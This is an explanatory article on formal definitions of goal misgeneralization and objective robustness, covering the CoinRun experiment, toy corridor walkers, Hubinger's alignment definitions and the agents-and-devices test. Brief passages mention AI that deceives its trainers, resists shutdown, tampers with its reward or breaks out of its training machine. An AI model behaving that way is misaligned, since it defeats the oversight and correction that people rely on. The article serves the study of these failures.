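# Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization and objective robustness

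## What the definitions are trying to capture

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers began to separate it from ordinary breakdown around 2019. Some definitions since then refer only to the system's behaviour, others to what it could do after a little extra training, and others to objectives represented inside its network. Introductions to the subject usually start with one experiment in a simple video game called CoinRun.

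### The agent that missed the coin

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games for testing learning systems. A program generates many varied levels, so a system cannot do well by memorizing a few. The player's character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and gradually shifts towards actions that score more. The network was scored for reaching the coin. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was at the right-hand end of every level.

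They then tested the agent on new levels in which the coin lay at a random, reachable position. The agent kept its skill, avoiding the obstacles and running to the right-hand end of the level. Sometimes it bumped into the coin on the way, apparently by accident, but often it missed the coin and carried on to the end.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, then tested them all with the coin always placed at random. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck separately from how often it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Agents missed the coin and reached the end less often as the share of random coins in training rose. At 2%, this happened about a third as often as it had originally, by one reader's estimate from the published plot. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often, and guessed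 that a few odd levels were enough to disrupt the simple strategy but not enough to teach the harder one. All these agents got the same reward for reaching the coin, so the reward alone doesn't determine which goal an agent ends up with, and the mix of training situations matters too.

CoinRun illustrates most of the terms in the definitions. A *policy* is the rule by which a trained system chooses an action from what it observes. In CoinRun, it is the network that turns the picture on the screen into a move. A *reward function* is the numerical score that reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize. Koch and colleagues write it as $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$, where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, so the function takes the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and returns a number. The *intended objective* is what the designers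 want the system to pursue. In these definitions it is the objective used in training, which in CoinRun is getting the coin. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it meets later, such as the change in the coin's position. Whatever happens after such a shift happens "off-distribution". A *proxy* is a goal that coincides with the intended objective during training but can differ from it later, as reaching the right-hand end did.

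The *behavioral objective* is the objective that a system appears, from its behaviour, to be optimizing. Koch and colleagues count a system as having one if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. They chose this wording to avoid crediting a randomly acting agent with a goal, and they do not assume that the network represents the objective internally.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also lists three conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust abilities, some proxy must roughly track the reward in training, and that proxy must stop tracking the reward at test time. These conditions are necessary and fairly easy to meet, but they do not guarantee the failure. Whether a network learns the proxy depends on its inductive biases, which are the learning method's tendencies to favor some solutions over others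 that fit the training data equally well. The paper's hypothesis for CoinRun is that the agent learned "go as far right as possible" because it is a very simple rule for choosing moves.

The coin and the end of the level were indistinguishable in training, so the agent could have learned to pursue either one, and its behaviour off-distribution fitted the unwanted goal. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pursue the coin, but answer that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. The objection that the agent did nothing wrong has some force against the word "failure", which judges the agent by what its designers wanted, but it does not undermine the observation about the agent's training and behaviour.

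Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the designers write down the wrong reward. A system with a misspecified reward scores well on it while behaving badly. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, but the agent scored poorly on it off-distribution.

### Plain breakdown

Most systems that fail off-distribution do so because what they learned in training no longer carries over. The slides for Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the conference version of the same work, class this as a capability failure and illustrate it with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game was corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a similar case in a three-dimensional world, where an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an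 expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They count this as misgeneralization, but not as *goal* misgeneralization.

The same agent failed quite differently when it was paired with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. It skilfully followed the new partner past the obstacles and collected a large negative reward, which was worse than the 0 or 1 that an agent standing still or moving at random would usually have scored. Koch and colleagues make the general point that the only risk from an incapable agent is an accident, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the true reward. This difference in risk is the practical reason for giving the second kind of failure its own name and for caring how to distinguish the two.

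### A corridor with three walkers

CoinRun is too complex to calculate with by hand, so a much smaller environment is useful. In a corridor of 21 cells, numbered from left to right, a walker starts in cell 11 and makes ten moves, each one cell left or right. It can see where the coin is, and it earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The coin is in cell 21 during training and in cell 1 at test.

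One policy always goes right, another always goes towards the coin, and a third moves left or right with equal probability at each step. The third policy reaches a given end only if all ten moves go in that direction, which has probability $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$.

| Walker | Average reward in training | Average reward at test |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 |
| Towards the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1/1024 | 1/1024 |

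In training, the first two walkers make the same ten moves. Let $R_{\text{coin}}$ be the reward function that gives 1 for entering the coin's cell, and $R_{21}$ the one that gives 1 for entering cell 21. As long as the coin stays in cell 21, these two functions agree on every possible event in the corridor, so no amount of training data can show which of them a successful walker is maximizing. The goal is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that the available evidence does not determine it uniquely. At test the functions disagree completely, and the right-walker gets no reward under $R_{\text{coin}}$, which is very slightly less than the random walker's expected reward.

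If the coin is in cell 1 in 2% of the training walks, the right-walker's average reward falls to 0.98 while the coin-walker's stays at 1. The gap is small, but a learning method needs some difference in score to work on, and before there was none. This is only a loose parallel to the 2% experiment in CoinRun, where the coin appeared in many different places.

The corridor example also leaves out competence. The CoinRun agent shows its competence by dodging enemies and clearing obstacles in levels it has never seen. A walker that always goes right shows almost none, since a wind-up toy would do the same. It could be described as pursuing cell 21, pursuing rightward motion, or pursuing nothing and being stuck on one action.

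### How the name changed

The distinction is older than its present name. Koch and colleagues trace one precursor to 2018, when Jan Leike and co-authors described a "reward-result gap" between the objective a model trains on and the one it appears to optimize. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, August 2019) shaped the later vocabulary. This short forum post developed an idea left over from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a longer report on mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. Mikulik observed that such a model can do badly off-distribution either by breaking or by competently achieving something else. He proposed measuring robustness on two axes, "something like" capabilities and alignment, instead of as one number. On this view, more robustness can be undesirable, because people might prefer that some systems be completely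 confused in a new situation than competently pursue the wrong objective.

The obvious measure of ordinary robustness is the drop in performance on the training objective between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Mikulik acknowledged that he had no such measure for the two axes and offered them as an intuitive framing.

In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (November 2020), Hubinger named the axes capability robustness and objective robustness. The first is, roughly, doing well at whatever the agent appears to be pursuing, and the second is appearing to pursue the right thing. Koch, Langosco and colleagues kept these terms in 2021 and described the CoinRun result as an "objective robustness failure", to their knowledge the first demonstrated empirically.

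The peer-reviewed version, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues published in July 2022, replaced "objective robustness" with "goal misgeneralization" in its title. In their revised text, Koch and colleagues credit the new name to Rohin Shah and say they adopted it to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. Shah's own paper with Varma and others came out that October. The older and newer literatures are therefore about the same thing, though "objective robustness" names a property that a system can have and "goal misgeneralization" names what happens when the system lacks it. "Capability misgeneralization" is the corresponding name for cases where the system's capabilities fail to generalize.

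### Loose usage, and what a definition should do

The term "goal misgeneralization" is now used well beyond the people who coined it, and less precisely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts for policymakers, introduce it as the case in which a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data". Their glossary calls it a training failure in which a system "learns a goal consistent with its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data". Neither wording requires that the system keep its abilities. Koch and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned cows from pictures of Alpine pastures and typically fails to recognize a cow on a beach. That classifier has drawn an incorrect general lesson from its training data, but it would not have counted in 2021 as an objective robustness failure.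 The report's passage is about models that acquire unwanted goals, its example is CoinRun, and the report elsewhere describes agents that retain capabilities while pursuing unintended goals. But the glossary definition omits retained abilities, which are central to the concept.

Other recent papers stretch the term in different ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists goal misgeneralization beside reward hacking (finding shortcuts to a high score) as a problem that humans may introduce during design and development. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines it as learning a goal that appears correct in training but turns out wrong at deployment. This is close to the original sense, but the paper also counts reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that delivers the reward, as a kind of goal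 misgeneralization. Successful tampering would presumably produce a very high score, whereas the CoinRun agent's score went down. *Institutional AI* (2026) keeps the requirement that the agent retain its abilities, but treats the CoinRun results as direct evidence of "spontaneous goal emergence". The experimenters claimed much less, since their notion of a behavioral objective is a device for prediction.

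To settle such disputes, a definition has to exclude plain incompetence. In the corridor, it must exclude the random walker, however little reward it collects, and the agent with the upside-down view. It must also include CoinRun, the case the term was made for. These requirements conflict slightly, because competence is usually judged by a high score and the CoinRun agent scores low at test. Any definition therefore needs a second way to recognize ability.

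Shah and colleagues used similar conditions to choose examples. The model should behave well in training and badly in deployment, and it should still show clear capabilities. It should also be possible to attribute a goal to the model, meaning there is a non-trivial task on which it scores nearly as well as possible. These conditions don't require that a second person looking at the same model reach the same conclusion.

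The remaining demand is that two independent observers should reach the same verdict, and it looks like the hardest to meet. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that nobody can yet show conclusively that the published examples involve a learned goal of the relevant kind, and quotes a researcher who admits to "a bit of a judgment call". Accounts differ even for CoinRun. Koch and colleagues first wrote that the agent had learned to reach the far right end of the level, Bengio and colleagues write that it went to the coin's original location, and *Institutional AI* describes it as having a preference for a direction. These descriptions predict much the same behavior on ordinary levels, but when the original team made the end wall permeable, the agent kept going right, through the wall. Disagreement about which wrong goal an agent has may be tolerable, as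 long as everyone agrees that it has one. The right-walker in the corridor is a more serious problem, because one observer can report a wrong goal and another a jammed mechanism after watching the same ten steps.

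## Capability robustness and objective robustness as two separate properties

The agent that walked right in the corridor was judged in two ways because "it failed at test" can mean either that it had the wrong goal or that its abilities broke down. The earliest attempt to separate these failures was to assess two properties of a system: whether its abilities carry over to new situations, and whether its goal does.

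### Two axes instead of one score

Mikulik developed his two axes, capabilities and alignment, with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger. A model's score on the base objective (the objective used in training) drops both when the model breaks off-distribution and when it competently pursues something else. The competent failure worried Mikulik more, because a capable enough system might, for instance, interfere with people trying to shut it down. He matched the two kinds of failure to Paul Christiano's earlier distinction between benign and malign failures.

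A small change to the corridor shows what a second axis measures. A family of walkers, one for each value of $q$, always go right in training, when the coin is in cell 21. At test, the coin is in cell 1, and each walker steps right with probability $q$ and left otherwise. A walker gets the coin only by going left ten times in a row, so its average reward at test is $(1-q)^{10}$, which is at most 1/1024 whenever $q \geq 1/2$. Its chance of reaching cell 21 is $q^{10}$, which is about 0.001 at $q = 1/2$, 0.35 at $q = 0.9$ and 1 at $q = 1$.

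The drop in reward, the usual measure of robustness, is almost the same for every walker in the family. Yet the walker with $q = 1$ reaches the wrong end every time, while the one with $q = 1/2$ mostly wanders around the middle. Mikulik's picture would spread these walkers along the capability axis. Placing them there requires knowing what each walker is pursuing, which is what Hubinger tried to define.

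### Hubinger's definitions

Hubinger's 2020 post bases its terminology on the behavioral objective, which he formally defines as "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning". Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, and "perfect" means, roughly, in the limit of infinite data. Hubinger then considers the optimal policy for the recovered objective, which is what the agent would do if it never made any "mistakes".

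His definitions run as follows:

- An agent is *impact aligned* with humans if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.
- An agent is *intent aligned* if the policy that is optimal for its behavioral objective would be impact aligned with humans.
- An agent is *robust* if it performs well on the base objective even off-distribution.
- An agent is *objective robust* if the policy that is optimal for its behavioral objective would be impact aligned with the base objective.
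- An agent is *capability robust* if it performs well on its behavioral objective even off-distribution.
- An objective function is *outer aligned* if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned.

"Impact aligned with the base objective" extends a phrase that Hubinger had defined only for humans. Presumably it means that the policy does nothing that scores badly on the base objective. The CoinRun agent's behavioral objective is something like reaching the right-hand end, and it performs well on that in levels it has never seen, so it is capability robust. The best possible policy for reaching the right-hand end ignores the coin, so under this reading of impact alignment the agent isn't objective robust.

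Hubinger chose the definitions so that they would fit together as implications:

$$\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{objective robustness} \Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}$$

$$\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} \Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}$$

If the base objective measures what people care about, and the agent's behavioral objective agrees with it, then the behavioral objective is good. An agent with a good objective that also pursues it effectively in new situations will act well in them. The conditions can also be grouped so that objective robustness and capability robustness together give robustness, and robustness together with outer alignment gives impact alignment. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent could behave well without meeting all of them.

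Hubinger uses the scheme to classify familiar problems. Training a model to maximize paperclips is a failure of outer alignment, because a perfectly trained paperclip maximizer would still be disastrous. A model that deceives its trainers is trying to do the wrong thing, so he classifies deception as a failure of intent alignment and, more specifically, of objective robustness. The scheme also has an arrow from inner alignment to objective robustness, but it applies only to mesa-optimizers. Demski's 2021 post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* would instead define intent alignment in terms of the mesa-objective.

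The reference to an *optimal* policy came from an exchange in the comments. An earlier wording required only that the behavioral objective be "aligned with humans", and a commenter asked how hard the agent was supposed to be pursuing it. A weak robot whose objective is to beat you at chess just makes good chess moves, but a stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug your tea. Under Hubinger's revised wording, if the optimal policy for winning at chess includes drugging the tea, even the weak robot is not intent aligned, although it has only ever made good chess moves. The revision keeps the agent's objective independent of its ability to achieve it, which any two-property scheme needs.

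### The case for keeping the properties apart

Capability robustness and objective robustness deserve separate names if each can fail while the other holds. The CoinRun agent is an example of objective robustness failing alone, since it kept its competence but not its goal. An example of capability robustness failing alone was harder to find. In the comments on Mikulik's note, a reader asked for a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Someone suggested an image classifier that gets a picture of a panda wrong, and the reader replied that if the objective is "classify pandas accurately", the classifier fails at that too.

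A better example in the same thread comes from robotics. Some robots choose their movements by searching for a trajectory that scores highly on a hand-written reward function. In a new setting, the search is often too hard for the algorithm, and the robot does badly. Many of the best planners improve a trajectory through small local adjustments, so on a difficult task they need a half-decent starting trajectory, which they may not have. This is purely a capability failure, because the robot's objective is the one its designers intended. The objective is written in the code, so nobody has to infer it from the robot's behaviour.

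The commenter who gave this example added two practical arguments. The first is that people tell incompetence from bad intent in one another all the time, and with a trained model they can also experiment, for example by training it a little further or changing its instructions, to see which kind of failure they have. The second is that capability failures will probably go away as systems grow, whereas alignment failures might get worse, so knowing which kind of failure they have helps researchers decide what to work on. This second argument is a reason to want the distinction, but it doesn't help anyone draw it.

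The robot example gives the strongest support for treating capability robustness and objective robustness as separate properties, because the robot's objective is written down separately from its behaviour. No one has found a separately stored objective in a network trained on CoinRun. Under Hubinger's definitions, the objective therefore has to be inferred from behaviour, which causes problems.

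### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Koch, Langosco and their co-authors set out the problem in June 2021, in a discussion of terminology that accompanied their CoinRun results. Suppose first that perfect inverse reinforcement learning takes the observed behaviour to be optimal. For a policy $\pi$ in the corridor, it then looks for a reward function $R$ such that

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{10} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

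where $s_t$ is the state before the $t$-th move and $a_t$ is the move. A solution always exists. A reward of zero for everything will do, since every policy is then equally good. For any policy that picks one definite move in each state, there is also a less vacuous solution:

$$R_\pi(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This reward function just restates the policy, giving the walker one point each time it makes the move $\pi$ would make. Over ten moves, $\pi$ earns 10 points, the maximum possible, and any walker that departs from $\pi$ earns less.

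*Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledged in 2019 that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have a behavioral objective, though the bottle cap's objective, to behave like a bottle cap, is "neither interesting nor useful to know". Koch and colleagues described the consequence for capability robustness and objective robustness. With infinite data, the recovered objective covers every situation, including those off-distribution, and the agent is optimal for it in all of them. The agent therefore always performs well on its behavioral objective, so every agent is capability robust.

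A fourth walker in the corridor shows why this is absurd. It always goes right when the coin is in cell 21. When the coin is in cell 1, it steps right from cell 11 and left from cell 12, so after ten moves it is back where it started. This is plainly a breakdown, yet the walker earns 10 out of 10 under its own $R_\pi$ both in training and at test, so it counts as perfectly capability robust. It also counts as an objective robustness failure, because the optimal policy for its behavioral objective is to move back and forth, which earns nothing under $R_{\text{coin}}$. The agent with the upside-down view, stuck at the top of its map, is reclassified in the same way. Every failure becomes a failure of objective, leaving none in the category meant for plain incompetence.

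Koch and colleagues considered measuring capability robustness against the base objective instead. The ditherer then fails, as it should. But an incapable agent still has a behavioral objective that differs from the base objective, so every capability failure is also an objective failure, and the division between the two is lost again. In the limit, the definition even makes the question of alignment redundant, because anyone who knows what a model would do in every possible situation already knows whether it is safe.

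Inferring the behavioral objective from training behaviour alone doesn't help either. An observer could not choose between $R_{\text{coin}}$ and $R_{21}$ for the right-walker, and these differ in exactly the situation where a prediction is needed.

In a comment on Mikulik's note, William_S proposed a partial solution, which is to infer a reward function from what the system does off-distribution, train a fresh system until it does as well on that reward function, and count the training steps it needs. Using this count as the measure of capability would leave less room for human judgement about what looks competent. It gives a sensible result for the right-walker, which rates as barely capable because a fresh walker rewarded for each step to the right will learn to match it almost at once. Matching the CoinRun agent would take much more training. The measure fails when behaviour is hard to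 copy but pointless. A network with scrambled weights might move in an elaborate, meaningless pattern that a fresh network could need a very long time to reproduce exactly, so the count would rate the scrambled network among the most capable.

### Allowing for mistakes

The obvious repair is to stop assuming that behaviour is optimal. People do this constantly when they infer one another's aims. For example, they don't conclude that somebody who walks into a glass door was trying to hit it. Formally, one treats the observed policy as the joint product of an objective and a possibly flawed planner, the process that turns the objective into actions. The recovered objective is then closer to what the agent is "trying" to do, and because the agent can fail at it, capability robustness is a meaningful property again.

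Koch and colleagues saw no way to determine which features of behaviour are flaws in the planner and which are odd preferences. In the corridor example, whether the failure is one of capability robustness or objective robustness depends entirely on that choice.

| Walker | How the observer reads its moves at test | Behavioral objective | Capability robust? | Objective robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
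| Right-walker | It does what it wants | Move right | Yes | No |
| Right-walker | It cannot turn left | Reach the coin | No | Yes |
| Ditherer | It does what it wants | Make exactly these moves | Yes | No |
| Ditherer | A leftward coin confuses it | Reach the coin | No | Yes |

Most people would choose the top row for the right-walker, by analogy with CoinRun, and the bottom row for the ditherer. Choosing both requires treating the dithering as a flaw and the walking right as a preference. That may be reasonable, because walking right is simple and gets the agent somewhere, while dithering doesn't look like something anyone would want. But Hubinger's definitions include neither reason, and the moves themselves are consistent with all four rows.

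Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had made a related point about planners in general, which came up in the thread about robots. If you interpret a suboptimal planner's behaviour as optimal, you infer a different reward function from the one it was given. This can happen even with the robot whose reward is written in code. Someone who hadn't seen the code could conclude that the robot was skilfully pursuing a reward for its clumsy trajectories.

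The commenter who brought up the robots thought that this took the argument too far, because the result shows that nobody can split behaviour into capabilities and objectives without extra assumptions, and people usually have extra information to base assumptions on. That seems right. If an engineer opens the right-walker and finds a seized left wheel, the second row of the table is the better explanation. But the reply concedes that this information comes from outside the behaviour, so "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning" doesn't refer to a single objective until somebody specifies which extra information to use. Theorems about identifiability make the same point more precisely.

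### How well is "well"?

A reviewer of Hubinger's post raised a problem with the definition of capability robustness that would remain even if the behavioral objective were clear. The definition calls an agent capability robust if it "performs well" in new situations, but doesn't specify what counts as performing well or what one may assume about those situations. The no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does better than the others across all conceivable problems, imply that no agent can do too well off-distribution unless something limits how strange the new situations may be. The reviewer guessed that a capability robust agent must either keep learning or recognize when it can't handle a situation and fail gracefully.

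The looseness matters for the second of Hubinger's implications. The reviewer's example is a well-meaning AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous AI. The researcher is intent aligned but not impact aligned, because the researcher's actions are catastrophic. The implication then requires that the researcher not be capability robust. But the reviewer could not see in what sense someone skilled enough to build a transformative machine lacked robust capabilities.

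Suppose the corridor has an irreplaceable vase in cell 1 and the coin in cell 21, and a walker's behavioral objective is reaching the coin. The optimal policy for that objective goes right ten times and never comes near the vase, so the walker is intent aligned. But in one walk out of a hundred, it goes the wrong way and smashes the vase, so its average reward is 0.99. If 0.99 counts as performing well, the walker is intent aligned and capability robust but still breaks the vase, and the implication is false. If 0.99 does not count, "well" has to mean something like "without ever making a catastrophic mistake". The implication is then true, but only because the definition of capability robustness already contains most of the conclusion.

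Readers also asked which distribution the "infinite data" in outer alignment should come from. Hubinger answered that he needed only optimal outputs on every input the model is ever given, including in deployment. One reader pointed out that a model could do this by memorizing a finite list of answers, without having what anyone would call good intentions. Hubinger also allowed that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where the original reward function has no clear value across the whole world. The behavioral objective raises the same question about data, because perfect inverse reinforcement learning also needs an infinite amount, drawn from some distribution.

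### Starting from generalization

Rohin Shah drew a different lesson from these difficulties and preferred not to separate capability robustness from objective robustness as sharply as Hubinger had. When he summarized Hubinger's definitions for his Alignment Newsletter, he said that he expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, more data and larger models, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

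Koch and colleagues called Hubinger's scheme the *objective-focused* approach and Shah's the *generalization-focused* approach. Shah's approach also splits the problem in two, but without using the agent's objective. The first task is to get the behaviour people want on the training distribution. The second is to make sure the model generalizes acceptably, meaning that it never behaves catastrophically on any input. "Outer alignment" then becomes a weaker property, because an objective only has to produce the wanted behaviour in training, regardless of how it would evaluate other situations.

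The argument for the change is that a base objective influences the trained model only through the situations in which it scores the model. Suppose two teams both want the walker to reach the coin, and both train with the coin in cell 21, but one uses $R_{\text{coin}}$ as its base objective and the other uses $R_{21}$. Every score is the same in both training runs, so from the same starting point the teams get the same walker. Suppose it is the right-walker. By Hubinger's definitions, if the walker's objective is read as moving right, the first team has an objective robustness failure. The second team has an outer alignment failure instead, because its walker agrees with its base objective. On Shah's approach, both teams have the same problem, which is that the walker did what they wanted in training and stopped doing so at test. This description seems the better guide to what either team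 should do next, such as varying the coin's position in training, and the teams don't have to settle which function they really wrote down.

It also covers systems that have no describable objective. A powerful model might run on many rules of thumb that worked well in training. Koch and colleagues thought that asking what such a model's objective is would tell you little about what it will do next. The model can still act competently in new situations while doing the wrong thing.

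On this approach, capability failures and goal failures are the two ends of a spectrum. At one end are systems that can do nothing useful in the new situation, and at the other are systems that are fully effective at something nobody wanted. The CoinRun agents sit near the effective end, but their position depends on how we describe what they learned. One could say that they failed to learn a general capability of pursuing coins. Koch and colleagues found it more natural to say that they learned to avoid obstacles and get through levels, and used that ability for the wrong goal. The walkers with different values of $q$ also form such a spectrum. At $q = 1/2$ the walker drifts, at $q = 1$ it goes straight to the wrong end, and no value in between marks the point where drifting turns into pursuit.

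Koch and colleagues accepted much of this but kept the term "objective robustness" for their own results, "as clearly as they can be distinguished" from ordinary failures. Shah, summarizing their discussion, strongly preferred the generalization-focused approach, but warned that his preference was not independent evidence for it, since the description of the approach came from his own talks and comments.

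The approach gives up the chain of implications that was supposed to end in a well-behaved system. A commenter on *Refactoring Alignment Attempt 2*, a 2021 post that tried to merge the two schemes into one diagram, accepted this loss. The commenter proposed aiming for good behaviour in the situations that actually occur, and retraining systems at intervals so that the world can't drift too far from the situations they were trained on. This gives no formal guarantee that a system will even try to do what people want in every situation. The commenter thought such a guarantee was hopeless, because it is hard to define "all situations" in a way that escapes the no-free-lunch theorems. The loss is smaller than it looks, because Hubinger's implications depended so much on the words "well" and "perfect".

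A more serious problem is that the spectrum doesn't settle particular cases. Nobody has defined a scale for it, so two observers can agree that a system is "somewhere in the middle" and still disagree about whether it has misgeneralized its goal. Whether an outcome is "acceptable" is also a human judgement, and the answer is the same for a walker that drifts away from the coin and one that marches away from it. Distinguishing the two requires bringing back some notion of the walker's goal. Koch and colleagues did this themselves when they described the effective end of the spectrum in terms of objectives "in the behavioral/intentional sense".

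The approach also depends on the distinction between training and deployment, which isn't always clear. One reader asked about a model that, partway through training, breaks into the computer it is training on and starts doing catastrophic things over the internet. The unwanted behaviour occurs during training, so it looks like an outer alignment failure in Shah's sense. But the model has also put itself into a situation unlike anything it saw earlier in training, which makes the behaviour look like bad generalization.

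## Goal-directed behaviour with low reward: the agents-and-devices definition

The spectrum between capability failures and goal failures has no clear boundary between drifting and pursuing a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already proposed a way to calculate one from behaviour alone, by comparing whether a system's actions are better predicted by assuming that it pursues some goal or that it follows some fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison, and Orseau joined them to run the experiment that checks it.

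### Agents and devices

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and how it is built. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues discuss three examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than saying it "wants" to reach the ground, which leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the very long list of weights a mechanical description would need.

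In the formal version, a *device* is a function that takes the system's inputs and outputs so far and returns probabilities for its next output. An *agent* is a system described by the utility function it optimizes. An observer can describe any physical system either way. The observer draws up a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents, gives each entry a weight, and works out how probable the observed behaviour $\tau$ would be under each list. Starting from even odds between the two lists, Bayes' rule gives

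$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues call this a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's lists and weights. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) later argued more generally that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a frame of reference.

Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues modelled agents as choosing a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ and averages over its possible values.

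"Agents and Devices" tests the definition on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent had one of the balloons as its goal, while the candidate devices reacted only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move. An object that went straight to the magenta balloon was clearly classified as an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was also classified as an agent because the blue balloon was so hard to reach. An object that ran in circles was classified as a device, as was one that turned whenever it met a wall. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicted the second object's moves far better than any of the four goals did, even though that object could be described as wanting to avoid walls. A random walk of 100 steps was classified as a device with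 probability 0.92, though neither description predicted it well.

### Definition 2.1

Langosco and colleagues take over this comparison in their own notation. A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one run. The agent mixture and the device mixture are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d).$$

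Here $R$ ranges over the possible objectives, which are reward functions, and $d$ ranges over the possible devices, which are policies. The weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ are the observer's prior probabilities for each objective and each device. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that device $d$ would produce $\tau$ in the environment, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce it.

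Under Definition 2.1, a policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

holds on average over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces in the off-distribution test environment. The observer can then also work out which objective the policy probably has, using

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

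This is the posterior distribution over objectives. Each objective's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability of the trajectory under that objective, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

The definition does not specify how an agent pursuing $R$ behaves. A popular choice, which Langosco and colleagues mention, is the maximum entropy model, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) \propto \exp(R(\tau))$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. Under this model, the agent's behaviour depends on the size of the reward as well as what earns it. In the 21-cell corridor, only one of the 1,024 possible ten-move walks reaches cell 21. If reaching it is worth 1 point, the model gives that walk a probability of $e/(e+1023)$, or about 0.003. If it is worth 10 points, the probability is about 0.96, although the goal is the same. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring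 Goal-Directedness*, noticed this dependence on scale in a related method and built a measure that avoids it.

### Ten steps to the right

The corridor is small enough to work through with simpler assumptions. Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be any of the 20 cells other than its starting cell. The agent steps towards the goal with probability 0.95 and away from it with probability 0.05, and stops when it reaches the goal. A device steps left or right at random.

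The right-walker's ten steps have a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001, under the device mixture. Under the agent mixture, only one goal explains them well. An agent heading for any cell from 12 to 20 would have stopped when it got there. One heading for a cell on the left would have had to make ten mistakes in a row, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion. That leaves cell 21:

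$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) \approx \tfrac{1}{20} \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.030.$$

The agent mixture predicts the walk about 31 times better than the device mixture. At test time, with the coin in cell 1, the right-walker gets no reward, so it meets both conditions of Definition 2.1.

The same calculation for other walks, each starting from the middle cell, gives:

| Corridor | Moves | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
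|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 cells | Ten right | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| 7 cells | Three right | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| 5 cells | Two right | 0.227 | 0.250 | 0.48 |
| 21 cells | Right and left in turn, ten moves | 0.0000002 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

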